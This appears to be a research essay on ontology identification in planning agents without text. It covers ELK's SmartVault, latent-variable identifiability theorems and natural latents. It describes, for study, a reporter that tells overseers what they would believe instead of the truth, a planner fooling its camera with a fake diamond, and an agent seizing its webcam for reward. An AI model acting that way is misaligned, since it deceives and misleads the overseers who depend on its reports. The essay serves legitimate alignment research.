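# Preparing for ontology identification in planning agents: which research bets pay off if language models are displaced

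## What ontology identification is and why planning agents raise it

Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of an AI system's learned representation of the world correspond to the things a human goal refers to. An ontology here is the set of variables and concepts the system uses to represent its surroundings. For example, a person might tell a robot to keep a diamond safe, but the robot's software may contain only a long list of numbers whose meanings came from training and weren't chosen by an engineer. Until somebody works out which numbers, or which combination of them, represent the diamond, nobody can define the goal in terms of the software's variables.

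Ontology identification is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, and it predates today's language models. Those models make the problem easy to overlook because they learn from text and answer in text, so anyone can type the word "diamond" to them. The problem becomes apparent again in planning agents, which choose actions by searching over futures that a learned model predicts. Several research groups now build such agents without any text.

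### How a planning agent works

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, present a planner small enough to take apart in a few lines. It has about 15 million parameters and works from camera images. Its training data are recordings of images and actions, with no rewards and no annotations. It plans in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the current image $o_t$ into a latent state $z_t$, a vector of numbers that stands for the situation.
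2. A dynamics model, or predictor, takes $z_t$ and a possible action $a_t$ and outputs an estimate of the next latent state, $\hat z_{t+1}$. Feeding each output back in carries the prediction $T$ steps ahead.
3. An objective scores the end point. The user supplies a picture of the outcome they want, the encoder turns the picture into $z_g$, and the cost of a plan is the squared distance $\|\hat z_T - z_g\|^2$.
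4. Search picks the actions. The program samples many action sequences, keeps the cheapest, samples again around those, and repeats. The agent then carries out the first few actions, takes a new image and plans afresh.

The encoder and predictor together make up the world model, and training adjusts both at once. One term of the loss is the error in predicting the next latent state. The other spreads the latent states out so that the encoder can't minimise that error by mapping every image to the same point. Neither term refers to blocks, hands or walls. The method also works at larger scale. V-JEPA 2, as *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) summarises it, needed only a modest amount of robot data to manipulate objects by planning in its representation space, with no training on the particular task.

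A picture is an odd way to state a goal because it includes details that may not matter. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a system whose latent state covers 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each. The raw cost averages the squared differences over all of these numbers. If the picture shows a cup on a shelf, patches showing the wallpaper behind the cup count as much as patches showing the cup itself.

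Let $H$ be the human concepts, $Z$ the set of latent states, and $U$ a goal that assigns a value to each situation as described in $H$. Search produces predicted states $\hat z_T$ in $Z$, but $U$ is not defined on $Z$. Scoring a plan therefore requires a map $g: Z \to H$, so that the score is $U(g(\hat z_T))$. Ontology identification means finding a correct $g$. Using a goal picture avoids the need for $g$ by replacing $U$ with distance in $Z$, but this works only as far as closeness in $Z$ tracks closeness in what the user cares about.

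### From the diamond maximizer to the vault

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early statement of the problem. An agent's goal may refer to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent needs a repaired goal before it can plan.

Four years later, *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) turned the difficulty into the exercise of specifying a program that would make as much diamond as possible if run on an unphysically large computer. Diamond has a precise definition (carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms), so the exercise avoids disputes about what humans value, but it is still hard. The companion article *ontology identification* uses AIXI to explain why. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its sensory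 input, in this case a webcam feed. Some of the programs that predict the feed well presumably contain a representation of the world, but there is no general rule for reading the number of carbon atoms out of an arbitrary program. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds doesn't solve this, because it gives AIXI a reason to take over its webcam instead of making diamond.

One could restrict the agent to hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms, with carbon as a labelled type that a goal can count. If the agent then sees evidence for nuclear physics, the simplest hypothesis still open to it is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. The agent would then try to maximize diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer. A sensible agent would instead decide that carbon had been nuclei with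 six protons all along. Yudkowsky calls this repair utility rebinding, but the article offers no candidate formula for it. The repair also involves choices that physics does not settle, such as whether carbon-14 counts. The same problem would arise without new physics if the agent discovered a more efficient way to represent the same diamonds. In a neural network, another round of training could plausibly cause it.

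The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave the problem its best-known modern form in a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ELK means getting a system to report what its internal model represents, including facts its overseers cannot check. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which is the map $g$ introduced earlier.

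*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose sensors and actuators guard a diamond. A planning agent runs the building. Its predictor takes the camera feed so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera will record. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for action sequences whose predicted videos that model will rate highly. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake produces the same video as one that keeps it safe. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have accounted for the swap somewhere in its internal computation.

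The natural remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that branches off the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The developers train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened, and hope it stays honest on hard ones. To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables that depend on one another probabilistically. Two different reporters are then possible.

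The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human describes the diamond as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and looks up which of these descriptions fits. The human simulator computes what a person would believe after watching the predicted video, using only the video and the actions and not the predictor's variables.

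| What happens | What the camera shows | Reliable human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robbery fails | Diamond | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| A robber walks out with the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | None | Gone | In the room |

In scenario $s$, the translator's answer is $D(s)$, the simulator's answer is $S(s)$, and the human label is $y(s)$. The developers train only on scenarios that people judge correctly. The viewer's belief is true in those scenarios, so as long as the predictor is right, $D(s) = S(s) = y(s)$ throughout the training set and both reporters have zero loss. Their answers differ only in the bottom row, where nobody can supply a trustworthy label. Adding such cases with naive human labels makes things worse, because people would write "in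 the room" and the human simulator would then fit the data better than the translator.

Christiano and colleagues try to rule out bad reporters with richer training data. A human operator who planned the tampering could write the labels, or AI assistants could help people understand more of what the predictor represents. For each scheme, they find a bad reporter that also fits the new data, such as one that reasons as well as anyone could within human concepts. Their last attempt has people adopt whatever Bayes net predicts best, but it fails because that net may have no "diamond" variable. These failures lead them to treat ontology identification as a separate subproblem, which they thought might be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

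*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the underdetermination precise with a theorem about training strategies that are indifferent between agents that perform optimally on the training distributions. Such a strategy may produce a simulator of the evaluator even when all the feedback was correct, provided the evaluator would err somewhere outside training. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is the simulator. The proof assumes that human and agent share one set of variables, so the reporter problem is hard even without ontology mismatch and the added difficulty of finding $g$. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine a network's internals as well as its answers.

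### Recovery, matching and robustness under search

The task has three parts, and a method can succeed at one while failing the others.

Recovery means that the latent state encodes the variable at all, and precisely enough. Neither is guaranteed. Planners of the LeWorldModel type are trained without reconstructing images, so the encoder keeps only what affects the next state, according to *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026). It could therefore lose something that matters a great deal to a person but has very little effect on the next frame. Even simple physical quantities can be encoded imprecisely. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) used linear regression to read the position of a robot's hand from the latent state in a cube-stacking task. The median error was 3.2 cm, while success requires the hand to end within 2 cm of its goal position.

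Matching means pairing the encoded variable with the human concept. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that one training method recovers the true variables of a broad class of simulated worlds up to a linear transformation. The recovered variables can therefore be mixed together, and they have no labels. Matching can be easy where ground truth exists. When Hara and Suzuki added the recorded hand position as a training target, the readout error fell to 0.14 cm. No such recording exists for "nobody has tampered with the camera", and the vault example depends on that kind of concept.

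Robustness under search means that the pairing still holds on the plans that search selects. Suppose the score of plan $a$ is $U(h(a)) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $h(a)$ is what would happen, in human terms, and $\varepsilon(a)$ is the error that $g$ introduces. On ordinary plans $\varepsilon$ may be tiny, but search picks the plan with the highest score, and the more plans it compares, the more likely it is to find one where $\varepsilon$ is large. A goal picture does not prevent this because, as *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out, the feature space in such planners is also the planner's objective.

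Inaccurate predictions can cause a failure that looks similar from outside. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) observe in *AdaJEPA* that planning can fail when a frozen model's predictions become inaccurate, especially when conditions shift after training. Better prediction fixes that problem, but in the vault the predictor is right and $g$ is wrong, so a better predictor only gives the planner more ways to fool the camera.

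Hara and Suzuki's results also show that a variable can be easy to read and still have no useful influence on which plan the planner chooses. On the stacking task, supervising the hand position alone did not raise the success rate (30.1% to 28.8%, within noise), while supervising hand and object together raised it by about five percentage points. The results come from one training run per model. The planner also still ranked plans by latent distance, so the results do not test a readout under search pressure.

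### What a language model has that a text-free planner lacks

Unlike the planner above, a language model can answer in human words and has learned from an enormous number of human descriptions of the world, so it must have some internal representation of how people use "diamond" and "stolen". The ELK report depends on this, because Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of honesty only if the model understands the question. They consider it sufficient that the model can predict how humans would answer more or less arbitrary hypothetical questions. A capable language model plausibly meets that condition. A network that has only processed images of a robot arm does not, and somebody would have to build its reporter from scratch. Its predictions are also latent states, so its overseers would have no predicted video to judge, as the vault's overseers did, unless someone trained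 a separate decoder.

None of this solves ELK for language models. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that the most common way to find out what a model represents is some variation on asking it, and cautions that no method is certain to recover a system's beliefs. Training on human text rewards a model for producing the words a human would write, which is uncomfortably close to specifying the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues made the same point in 2021, writing that as language models improve, it may become less and less clear whether their words explain their own beliefs or predict what a person would say.

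Ontology identification could be easier in a planner than in a language model in one respect. The ELK report considers penalising complex reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning while a translator needs only definitions of the relevant concepts. The counterexample is a predictor so large and so unlike human thought that the definitions are longer than the model of the human. A language model already contains much of that model of human reasoning, which a reporter can reuse. A planner trained on robot footage does not, so the simulator should be relatively more complex there. But the planner's concepts may also be further from human ones, which would make the translator more complex too. The argument doesn't establish which effect is larger.

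### The objection that there is no ontology to find

All of this assumes that a network has an ontology, which is open to doubt. The usual picture splits a network $F$ into a first stage $O$ that turns input into concepts and a second stage $R$ that reasons with them, so that $F(x) = R(O(x))$. This picture seems to come from introspection, and a trained network need not fit it. Its abstractions may be scattered across the layers, with no point where forming concepts stops and reasoning starts. Or there may be many places to split the network, each giving a different ontology, and no reason to prefer one.

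Christiano and colleagues answer a version of this objection. They write that their Bayes nets are a test case, and that a realistic, messy predictor is unlikely to make honest reporting any easier. This is a fair defence of their method, which rejects any strategy that has even one counterexample, but it does not show that a real network contains anything to find.

Planning agents allow a better reply, because their engineers divide the system into parts themselves. The predictor and the cost function receive the encoder's output, so the design determines what $Z$ is, rather than our interpretation. The task requires only some function $g$ that returns the right values, so $Z$ need not contain tidy symbols. There is also a theoretical reason to expect structure in $Z$. Friedl and colleagues cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent which stays capable under every shift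 in its environment must have learned the environment's true causal dynamics.

The reply has limits. Real agents are not capable under every shift. The predictor in LeWorldModel is a six-layer network, and an event such as a camera swap might be easiest to detect in those layers, not in the latent state they output. Even if $g$ exists, it may be too tangled for anyone to find. The objection therefore fails to show that planners have no ontology to look for, but it is still a useful warning that the search may be hard. Christiano and colleagues say they worry most about messy mismatches, which a person might not recognise as abstractions.

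### Four research bets

Displacement is the scenario in which planning agents, rather than language models, become the most capable general AI systems. There are four ways to prepare for it. Each is a bet because nobody knows how likely displacement is, and each competes for researchers with further alignment work on language models, some of which might carry over to planning agents anyway.

- Testbeds: researchers build planning agents in simulated worlds whose true state they know, and check whether a method finds the right variables and whether its readings hold up when search optimises against them.
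- Structured latent designs: engineers divide the latent state into parts with intended meanings, such as one slot per object, so that there is less to untangle afterwards. The object-level world model of Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, is an example.
- Convergence tests: researchers compare separately trained systems to see whether they arrive at the same concepts, as the theory of natural latents (variables that several different parts of a system each suffice to recover) gives some reason to hope. If they do, a match found in one system might serve for others.
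- Elicitation without language: researchers develop ways to get at what a latent state represents through probes (small models that read a chosen quantity from a network's activations), labelled examples or direct interventions, with no need for the system to produce a sentence.

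## Theorems on when a learned latent state recovers the real variables

All four bets would be easier if ordinary training already made a planner's latent state match the real variables of its world. Suppose the world has variables $w=(w_1,\dots,w_N)$, such as the position of a cup and the brightness of a lamp. A camera turns them into an image $x=r(w)$, where $r$ is complicated and unknown. The encoder $f$ turns the image into the latent state $z=f(x)$. A proof of identifiability shows that training makes $f(r(w))$ equal to $w$ up to some stated transformation, even though the learner never has access to $w$.

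If the proof leaves only the order and signs of the variables undetermined, each entry of $z$ still represents one real variable. If it leaves a rotation undetermined, each entry is a weighted sum of several real variables, and multiplying by the right matrix separates them. An arbitrary nonlinear scrambling does much more harm. $z$ still contains all the information, but extracting it may take another neural network and many labels.

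### Why independence alone does not identify the variables

Although the cup's position and the lamp's brightness vary independently, searching unlabelled images for independent factors fails to recover them without further assumptions. For this negative result, Klindt and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen and *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello and colleagues, 2019).

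Two variables are enough to see the problem. Let $w_1$ be the cup's position and $w_2$ the lamp's brightness, each following a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Now define

$$u_1=\frac{w_1+w_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{w_1-w_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians, and any image that is a function of $w_1$ and $w_2$ is also a function of $u_1$ and $u_2$. A world built from "cup" and "lamp" therefore produces the same images, with the same frequencies, as a world built from two cup-lamp mixtures, so more images would not help distinguish the two worlds.

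Other continuous distributions have the same problem. We can stretch each variable's scale until its distribution is a bell curve, rotate as above, then undo the stretching. The new variables are independent and have the original distributions, but each depends on both the cup and the lamp.

Recovering the real variables requires stronger assumptions about the world or richer data, such as interventions, labels or the order of events in time.

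### The LeJEPA theorem

LeJEPA, a method that Balestriero and LeCun published in 2025, uses pairs of related views. In a video these are two nearby frames, $x$ and $x'$, with latent states $z$ and $z'$. In the idealised form that Klindt and colleagues analyse, training solves

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\,\|z'-z\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I_N).$$

The first part pulls the two latent states together. The constraint requires the latent states as a whole to follow a Gaussian distribution that is equally wide in every direction. In practice, a penalty term enforces this approximately. The same term spreads out the latent states in LeWorldModel, which adds a predictor to this method.

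The theory makes three assumptions about the world:

- Independence: the variables are independent of one another, and each evolves by itself.
- Stationarity: $w$ and $w'$ have the same distribution.
- Additive noise: $w_i'=b_i(w_i)+\eta_i$, where $b_i$ is any fixed rule and the noise $\eta_i$ does not depend on $w_i$.

The main theorem also requires Gaussian variables and a particular rule of motion,

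$$w'=\rho w+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,\qquad 0<\rho<1,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a variable's value in one frame and its value in the next. Under these conditions the loss cannot fall below $2(1-\rho)N$, and an encoder reaches that floor only if $z=Qw$ for an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which means a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

The proof shows that curvature always costs something. Because the constraint fixes the variance of each output, minimising the distance between $z$ and $z'$ amounts to maximising each output's correlation with itself one frame later. An output equal to $w_1$ has correlation $\rho$. For an output proportional to $w_1^2-1$, averaging over the noise gives

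$$\mathbb{E}[w_1'^2-1\mid w_1]=\rho^2w_1^2+(1-\rho^2)-1=\rho^2(w_1^2-1),$$

so its correlation is only $\rho^2$. The Hermite polynomials ($x$, $x^2-1$, $x^3-3x$ and so on) continue the pattern: the one of degree $k$ has correlation $\rho^k$, and different degrees do not correlate with each other across frames. Any output is a sum of Hermite terms, and if $a_k$ is the share of its variance at degree $k$, its correlation is

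$$a_1\rho+a_2\rho^2+a_3\rho^3+\dots\ \le\ \rho,$$

with equality only when $a_1=1$. At $\rho=0.9$, an output that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855, and training can still improve on that. At the optimum every output is linear. Since the outputs also have unit variance and no correlation with one another, the matrix that produces them must be orthogonal.

Temporal structure therefore rules out the nonlinear scramblings but not the rotations. The cup-lamp mixtures $u_1$ and $u_2$ fade at the same rate as the original variables, so they give the same loss.

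The rule of motion uses a single $\rho$ for every variable. If the rates differ, the encoder may drop a variable. Suppose the cup has $\rho=0.99$, a person's hand has $\rho=0.9$, and the encoder has two outputs. The cup's squared position has a correlation of about 0.98, which is higher than the hand's 0.9, so the encoder should use its second output for a redundant function of the cup and drop the hand. Klindt and colleagues found this kind of substitution when they trained encoders on variables with unequal rates. This failure is worrying for a vault, because someone briefly reaching across the lens is a fast variable.

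Giving the encoder extra outputs might help, but nobody knows how many variables a real scene has. In tests with equal rates and fewer outputs than variables, the encoder recovered as many variables as it had outputs and did poorly on the rest. Which variables it recovers is an open question.

#### The Gaussian requirement

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. If every optimal encoder is linear in a world that meets the three basic assumptions, the variables must be Gaussian. The encoder recovers the slowest-changing function of each variable. This function is always increasing or always decreasing, so it preserves or reverses the order of values. It is linear only if the slope of the log-density, $(\log p)'$, is linear in $w_i$, which is true only of the Gaussian. With other distributions, the encoder can at best recover a warped version of the variable.

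The paper's claim that the guarantee holds "if and only if" the variables are Gaussian needs a qualification, given in its appendix. Gaussian variables can also follow abrupt rules of motion that satisfy the three basic assumptions but have different slow functions, and the theorem does not cover these cases. The proofs were checked in the Lean proof assistant, with standard results such as the Hermite facts entered as axioms.

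Klindt and colleagues argue that real variables may be Gaussian because quantities people care about are often sums of many small influences, which tend towards a bell curve. They call this an argument rather than evidence. It offers little reassurance for the SmartVault, where a lock is either open or shut, so its state isn't Gaussian. The positions of a stolen diamond and the robber carrying it also aren't independent, because they move together.

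Exact optimality matters less. If the loss exceeds its floor by $\delta$ and the covariance of $z$ differs from the identity by $\varepsilon$, some $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z-Qw\|^2\le D+(\varepsilon+D)^2,\qquad D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

The bound is loose when frames are very similar. With $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=0.01$, it is about 0.12 at $\rho=0.95$ but 0.76 at $\rho=0.99$.

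Simulations agree with the theory when its conditions hold. In worlds with 2 to 2,048 variables, a linear readout of $z$ explained more than 99.9% of the variance in $w$. At 4,096 variables, recovery failed until the researchers raised the batch size from 256 to 1,024. These runs used an encoder whose architecture mirrored the function that scrambled the variables, so they test the objective under very favourable conditions.

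### What a rotation leaves intact for a planner

Another theorem covers planning when $z=Qw$ and the cost of a plan does not change under rotation, so that $\ell(Rw,a)=\ell(w,a)$ for every orthogonal $R$, with the same condition on the cost of the final state. Planning in the latent space then gives the same actions and cost as planning with the real variables. The theorem assumes a correct model of what actions do, which the agent still has to learn.

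Distance to a goal qualifies if the goal rotates with the state, because $\|Qw_T-Qw_g\|^2=\|w_T-w_g\|^2$. A planner with a goal picture uses this distance as its cost, so the guarantee covers the case in which nobody needs to know what any part of the latent state means.

Recovering the variables up to rotation is not enough once the user cares about some variables more than others. "Return the cup to its mark and ignore the lamp" has the cost $w_1^2$ if the mark is at zero, and that cost changes under rotation. Suppose an engineer penalises the first latent entry, thinking it is the cup, when it is actually $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$. Moving the cup one unit away and dimming the lamp by one unit then adds no penalty. Klindt and colleagues say the theorem covers quadratic costs if the engineer specifies the weights $W$ in the learned coordinates, but add that such weights silently correspond to $Q^\top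 WQ$ in the real ones. The planner may therefore correctly optimise a cost that nobody wanted. Choosing the right $W$ requires knowing how the learned coordinates relate to the real variables, which is the ontology identification problem.

### The robot-arm test

Klindt and colleagues used a simulated arm with a shoulder and a wrist to test the effect of training data. Two angles determine the arm's pose, and the encoder saw only 64-by-64-pixel images. In one condition, they drew the angles from a Gaussian and changed them according to the theorem's rule. In the other, they kept the same arm and renderer but took frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the arm, and varied the gap between paired frames from 1 to 64 steps.

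With Gaussian data at $\rho=0.99$, a linear readout of the latent state explained 95% of the variance in the joint angles ($R^2=0.95$). With the policy's data, $R^2$ was most balanced between the joints at a gap of 8 steps, at 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist. At a gap of one step, it was 0.71 for the shoulder and −0.03 for the wrist, so the readout predicted the wrist angle no better than guessing its average. Neighbouring frames were so alike that the encoder learned very little from matching them.

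They also tried a simple form of planning. They drew a straight line between the latent states of a start image and a goal image, looked up the nearest stored image at each step, and measured the length of the resulting path. Over 30 pairs, the encoder trained on Gaussian data did about as well as a straight line in the true joint angles, while the encoder trained on the policy's data produced longer paths. The method did not search over actions, so this tests only the geometry of the latent space.

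The comparison doesn't isolate the Gaussian assumption, because the policy's data broke several assumptions at once: the wrist favoured two positions near its limits, the joints changed at different rates, and the shoulder sometimes turned past a half-circle. The evaluation images also showed Gaussian-distributed poses in both conditions, so the second encoder was tested on poses that were rare in its training data. This makes the gap harder to attribute, but performance on rare poses matters for a planner, since search can lead to states the agent has seldom visited.

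The result matters for agents that gather their own data because a competent agent mostly visits states that serve its goals instead of exploring evenly, so its data could drift further from the theorem's conditions as it gets better. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. That is easy for two joints in a simulator, but a vault controller would have to vary the robbers, the locks and the camera tampering just as freely, which is probably only practical in simulation.

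### From a rotation to individual variables

Two follow-ups from 2026 try to recover each variable separately. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) starts from a representation that is correct up to a rotation. A rotated Gaussian looks the same, so no test of the latent distribution can find the right rotation. *DSReg* therefore uses how observations depend on the variables to find it.

Suppose moving the cup can change pixels 1 to 3 and moving the knife can change pixels 4 and 5. The true variables then have five links to pixels. Rotating the two variables by 45 degrees gives two mixtures of cup and knife, each affecting all five pixels, for a total of ten links. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest links. Under its assumptions, this recovers every variable up to order and sign. The method works on encoders that are already trained.

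The main new assumption is that no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities. The sets may overlap, and one may contain the other. A second condition rules out coincidences in which the effects of several variables on one observation always cancel. Zheng and colleagues show that the first assumption is weaker than earlier structural conditions, but raw pixels could still violate it. A pixel belongs to a variable's set if the variable affects it in a non-negligible share of situations. If the cup and the knife can both go anywhere on the table, both can affect every pixel that shows the table, so their sets may be identical. DSReg also inherits the Gaussian conditions when it starts from LeJEPA's representation.

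*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) uses actions instead. Its method, A-JEPA, learns to predict the distribution of the next latent state from the current one and the action, while a second term discourages the encoder from discarding information. The paper proves that the best encoder recovers each variable up to order and an invertible change of scale, even if the variables are not Gaussian. The proof requires that the image completely determine the state and that, for $d$ variables, there be at least $2d+1$ actions whose effects on the dynamics differ enough to make a certain matrix invertible.

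The matrix condition is hard to meet. In the Gaussian-noise version that Liu and colleagues implement, half of the matrix's rows depend only on how actions change the noise in each variable. If an action moves an object without changing how unpredictable its motion is, those rows are zero and the matrix isn't invertible. The same happens if a variable doesn't respond to the agent's actions within one step. So the guarantee would not cover a world containing a robber who ignores the vault's controls.

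Recovery in simulation was less sensitive to violated assumptions than the theorem is. Liu and colleagues scored it by the average correlation between each real variable and its best-matching latent entry. The score rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty, and fell to 0.53 when they removed enough of the observations to make the state ambiguous. Perhaps the most useful result for ontology identification came from a visual control task, where a rival planner's latent state had an $R^2$ of 0.989 when a nonlinear decoder read out the whole state, but a matching score of only 0.485. The latent state contained nearly all the information about the real variables, but hardly any of them were isolated in their own entries.

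### Variables without names

Even a perfect result of this kind leaves the variables unnamed. Recording the cup's true position in a handful of frames should make the matching entry stand out, even though ten variables recovered up to order and sign can be assigned names and directions in about 3.7 billion ways. If the variables are recovered only up to a rotation, the readout for one variable has $N$ unknown weights, so about $N$ accurate and sufficiently varied labels determine it. Without identifiability, the latent state could be an arbitrary scrambling of the variables, which could need far more labels.

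Labels can also help find the variables in the first place. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* gives conditions under which comparing sufficiently diverse classes of observations identifies the hidden concepts behind them, without assuming what type of concepts these are. A person must still name the concepts, for example by looking at what cats and dogs have in common and calling it "furry".

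The harder concepts, such as "the diamond is in the room" and the more complicated "nobody has fooled the camera", are functions of many variables. What a viewer would believe is also a function of $w$, because it depends on the image, which depends on $w$. A perfectly recovered latent state therefore contains enough information for both the direct translator and the human simulator. Both still fit the labels on easy cases, and none of the theorems favours one over the other.

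How far can a finite set of labels fix a concept, then? There is an argument that a fully trustworthy method would have to prove too much. Take a yes-or-no question and an easy set $E_0$ of cases that people answer perfectly. Suppose a method uses those labels and a suitable predictor to produce a reporter with two guarantees:

1. It never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no".
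2. It answers "yes" in at least one case outside $E_0$.

The first guarantee makes the new "yes" answers trustworthy, so they can be added to the labelled set. Running the method again on the larger set $E_1$ gives $E_2$, and so on. If researchers can always find another predictor that computes something useful for the next step, it would seem that the process can continue until it covers every case in which the question has an answer.

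How a concept should extend to strange cases depends on what people want from it. If a surgical robot turned a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule, every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. Nobody would mind a mirror-image diamond. A labeller who had never heard of molecular handedness could not have supplied labels that separate the two cases. Factual answers about easy cases don't seem to contain the necessary information about what people value, and stopping the extrapolation in time seems to need the same information. The conclusion is that no automatic method can offer both guarantees from a finite, narrow set of labels. Nobody has turned this argument into a proof or shown that the repeated process would converge on the full set.

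One reply is to restrict the question to cases where its meaning is clear, so that the reporter never has to decide how to extend the concept. If unclear cases are included, the assumption that a suitable predictor always exists is implausible, and it isn't surprising that it leads to a strange conclusion. Another reply is to let the reporter answer "unclear". A planner only needs some plans for which the answer is plainly "yes", and there seem to be many situations where the diamond is plainly in the room even though people can't tell from the video.

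These replies work well for the diamond. They work less well for "the dog is healthy", because the mirrored dog looks like a clear case to anyone who doesn't know the chemistry. The repetition also depends on the first guarantee being absolute. If each round had an independent 1% chance of admitting a false "yes", 100 rounds would pass without one only about 37% of the time. The argument is therefore weak against methods that are merely reliable, though it suggests that they can't extend a small set of labels indefinitely. The world's structure might supply some of the missing information if it favours one way of extending a concept over the others, and the theory of natural latents gives some reason to hope that it does.

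## Theorems on what different learners and planners must share

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) summarises John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that complicated systems have small, useful summaries and that many different minds learn the same ones. A mouse running from a cat needs to track the cat's position and direction, as would almost anything else in its place. It gains nothing by tracking each of the cat's hairs, because noise soon drowns out their effects. If the hypothesis is right, a planner that has never processed text could still contain something close to our concept of a cat.

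Somebody would still have to find that concept. Wentworth treats this as a translation problem, asking how to convert a utility function over one model's latent variables into an equivalent one over another's. This is easier if both models receive the same data, because we can then look for latent variables that play the same role in predicting it. With different sensors, one model may have to infer a variable that the other measures directly. The existing theorems mostly address the case where both models receive the same data.

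### Natural latents

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world, such as two well-separated chunks of gas in a closed container. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent.
- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone determines $\Lambda$, and so does $X_2$ alone.

Temperature approximately meets both. We can estimate it precisely from either chunk, and once we know it, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in the other.

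Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that concepts of this kind carry over between models. Suppose a person and a planner make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, the person's concept $\Lambda_H$ is redundant, and the planner's latent $\Lambda_P$ mediates. Then $\Lambda_P$ determines $\Lambda_H$. Redundancy means that $\Lambda_H=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Mediation means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda_P$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. Both equal $\Lambda_H$, so $\Lambda_H$ is independent of itself given $\Lambda_P$, which is possible only if it is constant for each value of $\Lambda_P$.

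They also prove a converse. If the person's concept mediates, it carries over to every possible mediator only if it is also redundant. The planner might use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent, since conditioning on either one trivially makes the two independent. A concept that carries over in both cases must be readable from either part alone.

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, which Wentworth and Lorell illustrate with a coin. Somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The person's concept is which side came up more often in the first batch, and the planner's latent is the bias, with every value equally likely beforehand. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy almost holds, because the two batches usually have the same majority unless the coin is nearly fair. On average, the second batch leaves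 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. If $\epsilon_{med}$ and $\epsilon_{red}$ are the errors in the two conditions, the planner's latent leaves at most

$$\epsilon_{med}+2\epsilon_{red}=0+2(0.058)\approx0.12\text{ bits}$$

of uncertainty about the person's concept. The majority carries about one bit in total, so the bias nearly settles it.

The majority is not a natural latent, though. By a rough calculation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information and the majority accounts for less than one of them, so it is a poor mediator. The bias mediates perfectly, but 1,000 flips determine it only to within about 0.03. I expect many real concepts to face this trade-off between being easy to determine from one part of the world and explaining everything the parts have in common.

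These errors are also averages. An average of 0.01 bits could mean complete uncertainty about a yes-or-no question in 1% of cases, and a planner's search may favour those cases.

### Which concepts meet the conditions

The theorem makes four assumptions. The two models make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, though they may disagree about other things. They divide the world into the same two parts. The planner's latent accounts for all the dependence between those parts. The human concept is redundant across the two parts.

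Natural latents could favour either the direct translator or the human simulator, depending on how we divide the world into observations. In the SmartVault, suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two stretches of camera footage. "Something that looks like a diamond is on the pedestal" may be redundant across them, but "a real diamond is on the pedestal" isn't, because a perfect fake would look the same in both. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are instead two independent laboratory tests of the object, "a real diamond is on the pedestal" comes much closer to being redundant. But a planner that has only ever predicted camera footage has made no predictions about laboratory tests, so there may be nothing for the two models to agree on.

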